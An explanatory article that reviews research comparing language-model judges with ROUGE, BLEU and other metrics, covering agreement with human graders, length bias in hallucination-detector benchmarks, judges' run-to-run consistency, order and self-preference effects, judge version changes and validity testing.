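In studies that compare them on the same answers, language-model judges usually agree with human labels more closely than formulas such as ROUGE do, often by a wide margin. The margin depends on the kind of answer, and ROUGE can come close to a judge on text with standard wording.

### Right answers that ROUGE rejects

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE-L with a language-model judge on 200 answers that Mistral 7B, a small open model, gave to questions from Google searches. Under ROUGE-L, an answer counted as correct if its F1 reached the usual cut-off of 0.3. The judge, GPT-4o mini, received the question, the reference and the answer, and labeled the answer "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse". Three volunteers labeled every answer using the same options, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.799. Refusals counted as false answers.

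The researchers measured how well each method finds false answers. Precision here is the share of rejected answers that people also considered false, and recall is the share of false answers that the method rejected. (The precision and recall inside the ROUGE formula count words instead.)

| | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
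| ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.14 |

The paper doesn't define "agreement", but its numbers match Cohen's kappa if human graders found 70 of the 200 answers false. In that case, ROUGE and the judge each caught 67 of the 70 false answers, but the judge also rejected 24 of the 130 correct answers and ROUGE rejected 100. By these counts, ROUGE has low precision and misses few false answers, although one passage in the paper says the opposite.

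The researchers chose the sample to include many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. One of the two must be wrong on each of those answers, so the sample can show which one people agree with more often, but it doesn't give either method's error rate in ordinary use. The two also disagree often on unselected answers. When Mistral received all 3,610 questions without examples, ROUGE accepted 7.8% of its answers and the judge accepted 39.0%, so they disagreed on at least 31%.

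ROUGE's most frequent mistake was to give correct answers low scores because they were long. The prompt had told the models to answer as briefly as possible, but they often wrote more than they needed to. When asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model answered "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813". The reference was "1813", so only one of the answer's twelve words matched, and its ROUGE-L was 0.15. On another question, the wrong answer "23 episodes" scored 0.50 against the reference "24 episodes" and passed.

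These mistakes can also make a change in style look like a change in accuracy. The researchers ran Mistral again with five sample questions and short answers in the prompt:

| Questions | Accepted by ROUGE, without → with examples | Accepted by the judge, without → with examples |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open (Google searches) | 7.8% → 20.9% | 39.0% → 35.8% |
| SQuAD | 5.8% → 16.0% | 25.3% → 22.6% |
| TriviaQA | 29.0% → 53.8% | 64.8% → 69.7% |

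The examples made Mistral far more accurate on all three sets when measured by ROUGE, but its accuracy according to the judge fell slightly on two sets and rose by five points on the third. The examples probably taught Mistral to write answers as short as the references, which raised the answers' ROUGE scores even when they were no more correct.

### Detectors that mostly measured length

*The Illusion of Progress* is mainly about hallucination detectors, which try to flag false answers without a reference answer, for instance by measuring how unsure the model was. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are false, and many have used ROUGE-L to decide.

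The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

On Mistral's answers to the Google questions, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE's labels and 0.584 with the judge's. The paper reports a drop of 45.9%, but it divides the difference by the lower score. The drop is 31% of the original 0.852. Neither percentage accounts for guessing, which scores 0.5. Perplexity's lead over guessing fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

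The table gives average AUROCs over the three question sets, with no examples in the prompt. The method in the last row only counts tokens, so it is not a proper detector.

| Detector | What it measures | Mistral: ROUGE labels | Mistral: judge labels | Llama: ROUGE labels | Llama: judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | how improbable the model found its answer | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
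| Length-normalized entropy | uncertainty per token over several answers | 0.679 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.617 |
| Semantic entropy | how much several answers differ in meaning | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| EigenScore | how much the model's internal states differ between answers | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| eRank | how varied the internal states are within one answer | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.765 | 0.638 |
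| LogDet | a related measure of the internal states | 0.678 | 0.544 | 0.545 | 0.520 |
| Answer length | number of tokens | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.790 | 0.643 |

The paper concludes that performance dropped steeply for all methods. Mistral's averages did fall for every method, but by as little as 0.046. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the six detectors did slightly or clearly better with the judge's labels. The detectors' ranking also changed with the labels. EigenScore and eRank led with ROUGE's labels, while semantic entropy was the best for both models with the judge's.

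Answer length explains much of this. In the researchers' plot of Mistral's answers, those longer than 100 tokens always scored below 0.3 on ROUGE-L, right or wrong. ROUGE's labels therefore partly reflected length, so a detector that gives longer answers higher scores will seem to work. EigenScore had a correlation of 0.89 with the length of Mistral's answers, and eRank had one of 0.80.

On the Google questions, ROUGE marked 92.2% of Mistral's answers as false, while the judge marked 61.0%. If the judge was right, a rough calculation shows that at most 66% of the answers ROUGE marked false really were. A flawless detector that gave every false answer a 1 and every right answer a 0 could then have scored at most 0.83 against ROUGE's labels, which is lower than the 0.93 that answer length scored.

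False answers tended to be longer, so length helps somewhat in detecting them. When the prompt included examples and the judge supplied the labels, the average length of several answers had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, close to the 0.732 of semantic entropy, the best detector. For Llama the gap was wider, with 0.721 for length and 0.784 for perplexity. The researchers suggest that models add context to keep a wrong claim coherent, and that one error leads to others. A new detector should at least be tested against token count.

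The researchers also tested the effect of length directly by repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds words without adding information. With four extra copies, the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on the Google questions and from 0.843 to 0.919 on TriviaQA. The researchers do not name the detector, but the starting values on these two sets match those of perplexity with ROUGE's labels. Repetition changes these labels because extra words lower ROUGE-L. Candidate C, if written out twice, would drop from 0.35 to 0.21 and count as a hallucination.

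### Worked solutions to statistics problems

Word-matching formulas have difficulty scoring solutions to mathematical problems because two correct solutions can use different methods. Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026), in *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, gave 50 statistics questions to five small models: DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 7B, LLaMA, Mistral, and versions of LLaMA and Mistral that the researchers had trained further on statistics. Several human graders scored each solution from 0 to 5 for correctness, explanation and reasoning, and the researchers averaged their scores.

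The three statistics-capable models also served as judges. They received the question, a correct solution and the same grading scheme as the human graders. The table shows Kendall's τ between each scorer's scores and the human scores. Correctness counts for 40% of the overall score.

| Scorer | Correctness | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| BLEU | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| BERTScore | 0.05 | 0.02 |
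| SBERT (an embedding metric for whole texts) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek as judge | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Mistral, trained further, as judge | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| LLaMA, trained further, as judge | 0.47 | 0.54 |

A τ of 0.54 means that the judge ordered about 77% of the pairs of solutions the same way as the human graders. BLEU agreed with the graders on 55% of pairs, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. The study did not include ROUGE, which would face the same difficulty as BLEU.

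The judges were unreliable even when given a correct solution. One question concerns a gambler who starts with $50, bets $1 at a time on a fair coin, and stops at $0 or $200. The probability of reaching $200 is 50/200, or 0.25. A model set up the problem wrongly and answered 0.0519, but DeepSeek gave the answer 3.5 out of 5 on all three criteria and called it mostly correct.

DeepSeek was the worst of the three judges although people rated its solutions highest, so skill at solving problems is a poor guide to skill at grading them. On the original LLaMA's solutions, DeepSeek's scores had a τ of −0.05 with human correctness scores, while BERTScore reached 0.34. These figures are uncertain because there were only 50 solutions per model, but an evaluator can't assume that every language-model judge will outperform metrics such as BERTScore. All three judges also graded their own solutions, which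 may have affected the results.

### When almost every answer is good

Junqueira and Moreira (2026), in *The Inadequacy of Automatic Evaluation Metrics in Question Answering*, found a much smaller advantage for the judge. They asked four models 50 questions in Portuguese about the ocean, the Brazilian coast and climate change, each with a passage that contained the answer. Three native speakers rated each of the 200 answers from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The judge, GPT-4o, rated the answers on the same criteria, using the question and the passage but no reference answer.

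| Spearman's ρ with human ratings | Correctness | Completeness | Relevance | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.12 | undefined |
| ROUGE-L | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| BLEU | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.11 |
| METEOR | 0.04 | 0.11 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

With 200 answers, a correlation must be at least about 0.14 to be distinguishable from zero. On completeness, the judge agreed with human graders clearly better than the other metrics did. On correctness, its correlation of 0.15 is barely above that threshold, and its lead over ROUGE-L could easily be due to chance.

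Most of the answers were good, which makes any correlation hard to detect. The human ratings for correctness averaged 4.6 out of 5, and the judge's averaged over 4.9. The judge gave every answer a 5 for clarity, so its correlation with the human clarity ratings can't be calculated. The human ratings were also noisy, with weighted kappas between pairs of raters from 0.13 to 0.50. Low correlations under these conditions don't show that ROUGE would also fail on a set with many wrong answers.

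The missing reference may also have hurt the judge's scoring. One question was about the location of the well that received the first fully electric offshore installation of a certain system. The reference answer was Mossoró, Brazil. A model replied that the text did not specify the location, and the judge gave this reply full marks on every criterion, while the human raters scored it low.

The ROUGE ranking of the models also differed from the human ranking. Sabiá-3, a model built for Portuguese, had the lowest ROUGE-L of the four models (0.39) but the highest human ratings on all four criteria. GPT-4o had the highest ROUGE-L (0.50) and the lowest human rating for completeness. The models were instructed to write no more than one short sentence, but Sabiá-3 tended to write more. The raters did not score whether answers followed this instruction, so they could reward the extra detail. An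 evaluator who needed short answers might prefer GPT-4o.

### Long answers and human preference

To evaluate answers that need several sentences of explanation, researchers often ask people which of two they prefer. For *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) collected 1.3 million such preferences from existing datasets. They tested how often three judges chose the same answer as people in a smaller sample, where guessing would match people's choice half the time.

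| Method | Agreement with human choice |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o with definitions of nine qualities | 69.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 68.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.3% |
| Logistic regression on nine features | 68.3% |
| ModernBERT, a small model trained on the preferences | 66.4% |

The logistic regression adds up weighted differences between the two answers on features such as completeness, grammar and factuality. It did about as well as the judges, and its weights show what drove each prediction. Coherence and completeness had the largest positive weights, 0.59 and 0.41. Language models supplied six of the nine features, so the result is only limited evidence in favor of metrics that take little compute.

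Factuality had a weight of only 0.05. Perhaps most answers were accurate enough that factuality rarely separated them, or perhaps people often prefer an answer without checking its facts. As with the votes in the MT-Bench study, agreement with these preferences is weak evidence that a judge can detect false answers. Many of the preferences are also indirect. For questions from Reddit and Stack Exchange, the dataset treats a reply as preferred to an earlier one if it got a higher score. Nobody knows how often a second group of readers would make the same choices, so it is unclear how far 69% is from the best possible result.

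When GPT-4o disagreed with people, it chose the longer answer 248 times and the shorter one 171 times. Gemini also tended to choose the longer answer, while Llama was more balanced. The judges sometimes preferred answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This happened in 4.7% of the tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama and 15.3% for Gemini. Misspellings designed to fool a smaller model lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 11%, while synonyms lowered it by less than 3%.

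In a 2023 study by Xu and colleagues, ROUGE and BERTScore correlated only weakly with human judgments of long answers. Jahan and colleagues cite this study but did not test ROUGE on their own data.

### Where shared words track human grades

ROUGE agrees with human graders much better on German law exams. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested metrics on 45 solutions to 15 legal cases. For each case, one solution came from a person working without AI, one from a person using it, and one from a language model. Three reviewers graded every solution without knowing where it came from, and the language-model judge, GPT-5.4-mini, used the same 100-point scheme. The reviewers and the judge both had a reference solution. The table shows each score's Pearson correlation (*r*) with the reviewers' average grade.

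| Scorer | Correlation | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge | 0.76 | 45 |
| METEOR | 0.72 | 45 |
| BLEU | 0.70 | 45 |
| ROUGE | 0.68 | 45 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.32 | 22 |

With so few solutions, the gap between 0.68 and 0.76 could be due to chance. On the 15 solutions written by language models, ROUGE's correlation was 0.68 and the judge's was 0.64, so the judge had no visible advantage there.

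The judge can also put grades on the right scale, and its pass-or-fail decisions agreed with the reviewers' with a kappa of 0.60. Its grades were off by 10.8 points on average, while the highest and lowest of the three human grades for a solution were typically 23.9 points apart. To test whether the judge could stand in for a reviewer, Nagl and colleagues counted how many of the five reviewers it matched or beat. It matched or beat three on solutions written by people and none on solutions written by language models, though five reviewers are too few to settle the question.

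Better solutions tended to have higher ROUGE scores, but the scores can't be read as grades. The best system averaged only about 0.21 on these cases, so the 0.3 cut-off from short question answering would reject most good solutions.

The style of German legal exams helps to explain this. Students learn to name the rule that might apply, define its conditions, apply them to the facts and state the result. A good solution cites the same statutes as the reference and uses many of the same definitions, which leaves less room for paraphrase. A student who starts from the wrong statute will also use the wrong definitions, so a serious mistake changes many words. Long solutions also tend to get higher grades, but when Nagl and colleagues adjusted for length, shared words were still linked to grades, though less strongly.

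The advantage largely disappears on short legal questions. On the same project's 531 questions that call for a yes-or-no decision and a brief reason, ROUGE's correlation with the judge was only 0.25, compared with 0.69 on the language models' solutions to the long cases. A wrong "yes" can use much the same legal vocabulary as a correct "no", so ROUGE may give them similar scores.

Air traffic control also has standard wording, which aviation authorities prescribe to prevent misunderstandings. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the controller in a recorded flight over the San Francisco Bay and compared their messages with the real controller's. An expert rated 180 of the messages from 1 to 5.

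| Spearman's ρ with the expert | Single messages | Averages for the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| TF-IDF (shared words, with rarer words counting more) | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| BLEU-1 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

ROUGE-L ranked the models almost as well as the judge but was unreliable for scoring single messages. For example, two messages from the model Gemma 2 both had a ROUGE-L of 0.39, but the expert gave full marks to one, an altitude instruction, and 2 out of 5 to the other, which told an aircraft in the air to taxi. Both messages had the right call sign and sounded like a controller, which is enough to match many words of the real reply.

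The contrast with the legal cases probably comes from text length. A legal solution runs to hundreds or thousands of words, so a score for a single answer averages over many small signs of whether the writer has understood the case. A radio message has perhaps fifteen words, and one of them can make it dangerous. Averaging over many messages helps because models that use the standard phrases well also tend to give the right instruction more often. Sentence embeddings did badly on both tasks, perhaps because the texts within each task are all about similar things.

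The model-level figures need some caution because they cover only nine models. The researchers also selected the 180 messages using the judge's scores, with ten high, five middling and five low for each model, so the averages don't reflect how often each model gives good instructions. The expert saw the judge's scores while rating, which probably raised the judge's agreement figures.

ROUGE agrees well with human graders on tasks that resemble speech transcription, where a correct answer has few acceptable wordings and the important facts have standard names. Agreement is also higher when the answers differ widely in quality. The legal solutions ranged from weak to very good, while the Portuguese answers were nearly all good, so the choice of answers explains part of the difference between a correlation of 0.68 and one near 0.

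### Metrics checked only against another judge

Human labels are expensive, so researchers sometimes test a metric against a judge's scores instead. This can make the metric look much better than it should. Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend ROUGE-L for ranking models partly because its correlation with GPT-5.5 across the nine models was 0.93, but its correlation with the human expert was 0.81. The difference is larger for single messages. On the same 180 messages, ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.53 with the judge and 0.34 with the expert.

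A metric that correlates with a judge need not correlate with people, even if the judge does. In this study, the correlation was 0.53 between ROUGE-L and the judge and 0.67 between the judge and the expert. Given only those two numbers, the correlation between ROUGE-L and the expert could be anything from −0.27 to 0.98. If the judge's scores accounted for all of that correlation, its expected value would be 0.53 × 0.67 = 0.36, which is close to what the researchers found.

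Shared mistakes make the problem worse. If a metric and a judge use the same faulty reference, both will reject correct answers that a person who knows the subject would accept, and each shared rejection will count as agreement between them.

*The Illusion of Progress* relies on a judge for most of its results. The human labels cover 200 of Mistral's answers to the Google questions, and the judge, GPT-4o mini, supplied the labels for Llama and the other two question sets. Since the judge rejected 24 correct answers in the human sample, its labels don't give the detectors' true scores either. The evidence that ROUGE penalizes length is stronger, because anyone can repeat a sentence and recalculate the score without a judge.

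The paper also compares ROUGE with four other metrics, using only the judge's labels. ROUGE did best when the prompt contained no examples, with AUROCs of 0.88 for Llama's answers and 0.83 for Mistral's, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for BERTScore and 0.62 and 0.68 for BLEU. ROUGE therefore usually ranked an answer that the judge accepted above one that it rejected, and much of its error came from the fixed cut-off of 0.3. These comparisons have no human labels, so the order of the five metrics might be different if people graded the answers.

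A modest number of human grades can test such a result. Nagl and colleagues first found that ROUGE correlated with their judge's grades, then compared it with the human grades for the 45 solutions and found nearly the same correlation. The judge graded solutions with high ROUGE scores lower than the human reviewers did, with a correlation of −0.44 between ROUGE and the judge's grade minus the human one. If the judge had simply rewarded resemblance to the reference, it would have graded those solutions higher than the reviewers did.

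## Whether the same answer gets the same score

Once the software and settings are fixed, a formula such as ROUGE returns the same number for the same text every time. Perplexity is just as stable if the model stays the same, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. An LLM judge can change its verdict on an answer that nobody has touched. Evaluators can test for the main causes by changing one thing at a time:

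| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Chance in how the judge picks its words | Send the same prompt several times |
| Order of two answers | Swap the answers |
| Wording of the instructions | Paraphrase the prompt |
| Model version | Score a fixed set of answers again after each update |

### Sending the same prompt again

A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most probable token. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose between two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, and calculated how often they departed from their usual verdict:

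flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common verdict / all runs)

A judge that prefers the same answer in 40 of 50 runs has a flip rate of 20%. The average was 13.6%, but the flips were concentrated on some questions. For each judge, the median was 6% or less, while 8 of the 29 questions had rates above 20%. These figures probably overstate the effect of chance alone, because Yagubyan randomized the answers' order between runs. The two answers were also deliberately close in quality.

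At temperature 0, the average flip rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to how the service processes requests, for example to small rounding differences. Some newer models don't let the evaluator set the temperature.

Some judges repeat their verdicts more often than others. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent each of 972 comparisons twice to five models from 2026. On 439 varied user questions, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, Gemini 3.8 Flash 97.0%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 96.4%, Qwen3.8-27B 91.1% and Claude Haiku 5.5 90.7%. Two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo (95.9%) and GPT-4o (95.4%), were more consistent than Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5. On mathematics and science questions, where the better answer was easier to identify, all five 2026 models repeated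 at least 97% of their verdicts.

Numerical scores can vary more. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored 312 outputs three times each and gave the same score all three times for 68.6% of them. The largest gap between scores for the same output was 25 points. Each of the 39 tables had eight versions, and the top-scoring version, or set of tied versions, was the same in all three runs for only 16 tables. A developer who kept the top-scoring version from one run would often have kept a different version if they had used another run.

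Averages over many answers are steadier, but small differences between systems can still be due to chance. For *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, GPT-4o mini scored 200 answers per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, about as wide as the gaps between neighboring models in the ranking.

### Swapping the answers

Some judges favor the first or second answer regardless of its content. Evaluators usually check for this by presenting the answers in both orders. They count the verdict if the judge picks the same answer both times and record a tie otherwise.

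To measure the effect of answer order, Lukassen and colleagues take the share of verdicts that change when they swap the answers and subtract the share that change when they resend the same prompt. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 9.3% of its verdicts on resending, so if a swap changed 12%, the order would explain only 2.7 points. In their tests, the order effect was at most 6 points for the five models from 2026, compared with 21 for GPT-4o and 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

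A judge with a small order effect on one task can have a large one on another. On MT-Bench, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that the first answer's win rate was 0.4 points from 50% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and 4.1 points from 50% with Claude Haiku 4.5. But in *Tampered ML* (2026), where judges had to tell a research design from a version with a planted flaw, Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible order effects. When *BayesJudge* (2026) swapped the order of paired summaries, Haiku 4.5 changed its choice in 908 comparisons, and in 794 of those it picked whichever summary came second both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its choice in 142.

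One likely reason is that the order of the answers matters more when they are hard to tell apart. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) links inconsistent verdicts to small differences in quality, and says these close comparisons often matter least for ranking systems.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Blind to the Human Touch*, a study of what they call overlap bias. They collected 6,744 machine-written summaries and more than 94,000 judgments from nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The judges compared machine summaries with human summaries of the same articles, in both orders. To limit the effect of length, the researchers used human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked the models for about 100. They measured overlap with the human summary as the average of two ROUGE and two BLEU scores. To get more summaries with high overlap, they also had models rephrase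 human summaries while keeping long phrases.

The order of the summaries affected the judges most when overlap was high. Larger judges tended to pick the last summary, and smaller ones the first. All the judges except the smallest Gemma model preferred machine text most strongly when overlap was low. Fang and colleagues describe this preference partly as the judges favoring their own answers, but they also favored summaries by other models, including one with only 1 billion parameters.

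Nobody checked which summary was better, so some of this preference may be justified. The study also tested only fairly small judges. Still, these judges often preferred summaries that ROUGE would score low, which shows how far a judge and ROUGE can disagree.

### When a judge grades its own answers

A judge may rank its own answer first because that answer is the best. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares how a judge ranks its own medical answer with how outside judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than the outside judges did. Hiding the models' names did not reduce this bias, which was about 8% smaller when the judges could see the names.

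*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference when judges didn't know the source. The judges scored selections instead of written text, so there was little style to recognize. But when selections were labeled, judges gave higher scores to those labeled as their own and lower scores to those labeled as another's, whatever the true source. Together, the two studies suggest that both writing style and labels can cause self-preference.

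A judge may also prefer its own wrong answer because it can't solve the problem. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes checking how often the judge prefers an equally weak answer from another model of similar ability, and counting only the preference for its own answers above that rate as self-preference.

### New wording or a new model

Yagubyan also tested a second prompt that asked for the same judgment in different words. Each judge compared answers to ten questions 20 times with each prompt, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. An evaluator who rewords a prompt halfway through a project should therefore score the earlier answers again.

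Switching to a new judge model can change scores much more. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested judges from two model families on the same answers: Qwen3, in four sizes from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and MiniMax, in four successive releases from M2 to M2.7. The table shows how often the smallest and largest Qwen3 judges matched the correct or human verdict.

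| Dataset | Items | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (pairs designed to mislead judges) | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| PandaLM (pairs on varied topics) | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (user votes) | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| Judge's Verdict (single answers, three grades) | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% |

The larger judge was much better on LLMBar but no better on PandaLM. Between neighboring sizes, only the move from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought statistically clear gains, on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax release was clearly better than the one before, and the releases' accuracy differed by at most 2.2 points on the three sets of pairs. But judges with similar accuracy can give different verdicts, and two that are each right on 80% of pairs can disagree on up to 40% if they make their mistakes on different pairs. Swapping the order of the answers still changed 32.0%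 of the smallest Qwen3 judge's verdicts on LLMBar and 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's.

To find out what an update has changed, an evaluator can have the old and new versions score the same answers. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, did this with machine-learning research proposals and found three kinds of change:

| Change | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores mostly move up or down together | Qwen 3.6 scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than 3.5 | Adjust the scores |
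| The ranking changes | Gemma 4 scored weak proposals lower than Gemma 3 did, and strong ones higher | Score everything again with one version |
| The judge stops telling answers apart | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score | Don't use the new version |

The Mistral judge still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so an evaluator who read a few replies could have missed the problem. The average score the judge gave also rose, which would have looked like mere leniency.

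Measuring the effect of a judge update requires a second run of the old version, to show how much the scores vary without an update. After the Qwen update, 37% of the proposals in the top-scoring 30% were different, compared with 25% when the same version scored the proposals twice, so most of the turnover was ordinary variation between runs.

Updating a judge model can seriously distort comparisons of scores over time. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A school that updated its judge between two years could mistake such a shift for a change in its students' writing. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would have detected four of the five updates in the study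 at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

The old version may not be available for such a check, as when Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study. Evaluators should therefore save the scores for their fixed test set before an update and record which version produced each score. *ROSE* (2026), a judge-based metric for database queries, puts the model and its release month in the name of every score.

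### Three statistics that can mislead

Repeat runs and swaps require extra calls to the judge. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams, includes reliability statistics that need only one run and no correct labels. Zhu (2026) warns in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that these statistics can describe the test set more than the judge.

Zhu constructed short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims, so the correct verdict on every claim was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decided which claims each answer contained. The table compares its results on 180 answers with those of a scorer that makes no mistakes. An answer passes if it contains at least five of the ten claims.

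| Statistic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Error-free scorer |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Dependability index, Φ(λ) | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Share of correct pass-or-fail decisions | 0.93 | 1.00 |

KR-20 is high when answers that contain one claim tend to contain the others too, so it depends on how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations with Haiku's error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when the answers were similar in quality to 0.68 when their quality varied widely. A low value may mean only that the answers were similar in quality.

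The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, but it can be mistaken for the probability of a correct pass-or-fail decision. Someone who misread the error-free scorer's 0.54 this way would conclude that it gets almost half of its decisions wrong.

Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten claims as a sample from a larger set and estimates how often an answer's pass-or-fail result matches the one it would get on the whole set. For example, an answer about refrigerators might pass with five of these ten claims but fail with ten others. That possibility lowers even the error-free scorer's accuracy to 0.78.

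An evaluator can learn more about the judge by checking its decisions against correct labels. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the claims missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present. In one case, it decided that an answer about refrigerators mentioned an expansion valve when the answer did not. The study used one judge and artificial answers, so the error rates may not apply elsewhere, but the warnings follow from what the statistics calculate.

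### What averaging removes

If errors vary independently between runs, averaging *n* scores divides their standard deviation by the square root of *n*. In Yagubyan's study, repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a 10-point scale, so averaging nine scores would reduce it to about 0.2. For choices between two answers, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 runs to raise that agreement to 95%. But the majority is the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

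Sunkavalli's essay scores show how little repetition can achieve. Each of the 12 judges scored every essay three times at a temperature of 0.7, which made it possible to divide the variance by source:

| Source of variance | Share | Reduced by repeating one judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays and topics | 60.2% | No, and these are what scores should reflect |
| Some judges are harsher than others | 16.7% | No |
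| Judges disagree about particular essays or topics | 15.3% | No |
| The same judge changes its score between runs | 7.8% | Yes |

The last three rows are unwanted variance and add up to 39.8% of the total. Running the same judge repeatedly can remove only the 7.8% in the last row, about a fifth of the unwanted variance.

Averaging different judges also reduces the second and third rows, but it can't remove a bias the judges share. Eleven of the 12 judges scored the essays lower than human graders did, and the average of all 12 was about 88 points below the human scores. Those human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, so they contain errors too, but the judges were also harsher than two trained graders on a set of English essays. To correct the bias, an evaluator needs some human scores.

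Majority votes have the same limit. When Yang and colleagues took the majority of five verdicts per pair from the smallest Qwen3 judge on LLMBar, accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%. The errors of repeated Qwen3 verdicts had correlations of 0.944 to 0.972. At a correlation of 0.95, five verdicts are worth about 1.04 independent ones, according to the formula for panels of judges.

An order effect can remain however many times a judge is given the answers in the same order, but averaging over both orders can cancel it. Lukassen and colleagues tested a small model called Tev1, which returns a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. When they sent the same prompts again, Tev1 repeated all its verdicts on the user questions, but swapping the order of the answers changed about 24% of them. Averaging its probabilities over both orders removes this effect because each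 answer then appears once in each position.

ROUGE has no random error, so averaging repeated runs doesn't change its scores. After a thousand runs, candidate B, which has the wrong year, would still average 0.80, and candidate C, which has the right year, would still average 0.35.

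## Whether the score measures the quality it names

ROUGE is perfectly repeatable but can still favor the wrong answer, so validity must be tested separately. Chen and colleagues propose a two-part test. A score should stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the quality being measured, and it should change when an edit does. Most earlier studies of judges checked only the first part, for example by changing the formatting of an answer.

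### Invariance and sensitivity

Invariance, or S, is the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same. Sensitivity, or R, is the share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes. Both range from 0 to 1, and a score is valid only if both are high.

A high S does not imply a high R, or the reverse. A judge that marks everything "correct" never changes its verdict, so its S is 1 and its R is 0. If a judge changes its verdict after every edit, its S is 0 and its R is 1. Every combination in between is also possible, because S and R come from separate sets of edits. Averaging S and R hides the problem, since both of these useless judges would get 0.5.

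If a judge gives grades, the evaluator also has to decide how to turn them into verdicts, and that decision can raise R while lowering S. To control for this, Chen and colleagues chose a cut-off for each judge that kept S at 0.90 or higher before comparing R.

### Overclaiming in scientific sentences

The test covered one quality, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. A language model made a single edit to a sentence, such as replacing "some" with "all" or deleting "may", and a model from a second family checked that the facts had not changed. Three people then read each pair of sentences, without knowing which was the original, and judged whether either claimed more than the evidence supported. If a model had judged this instead, the test would have measured only whether models agree with each other.

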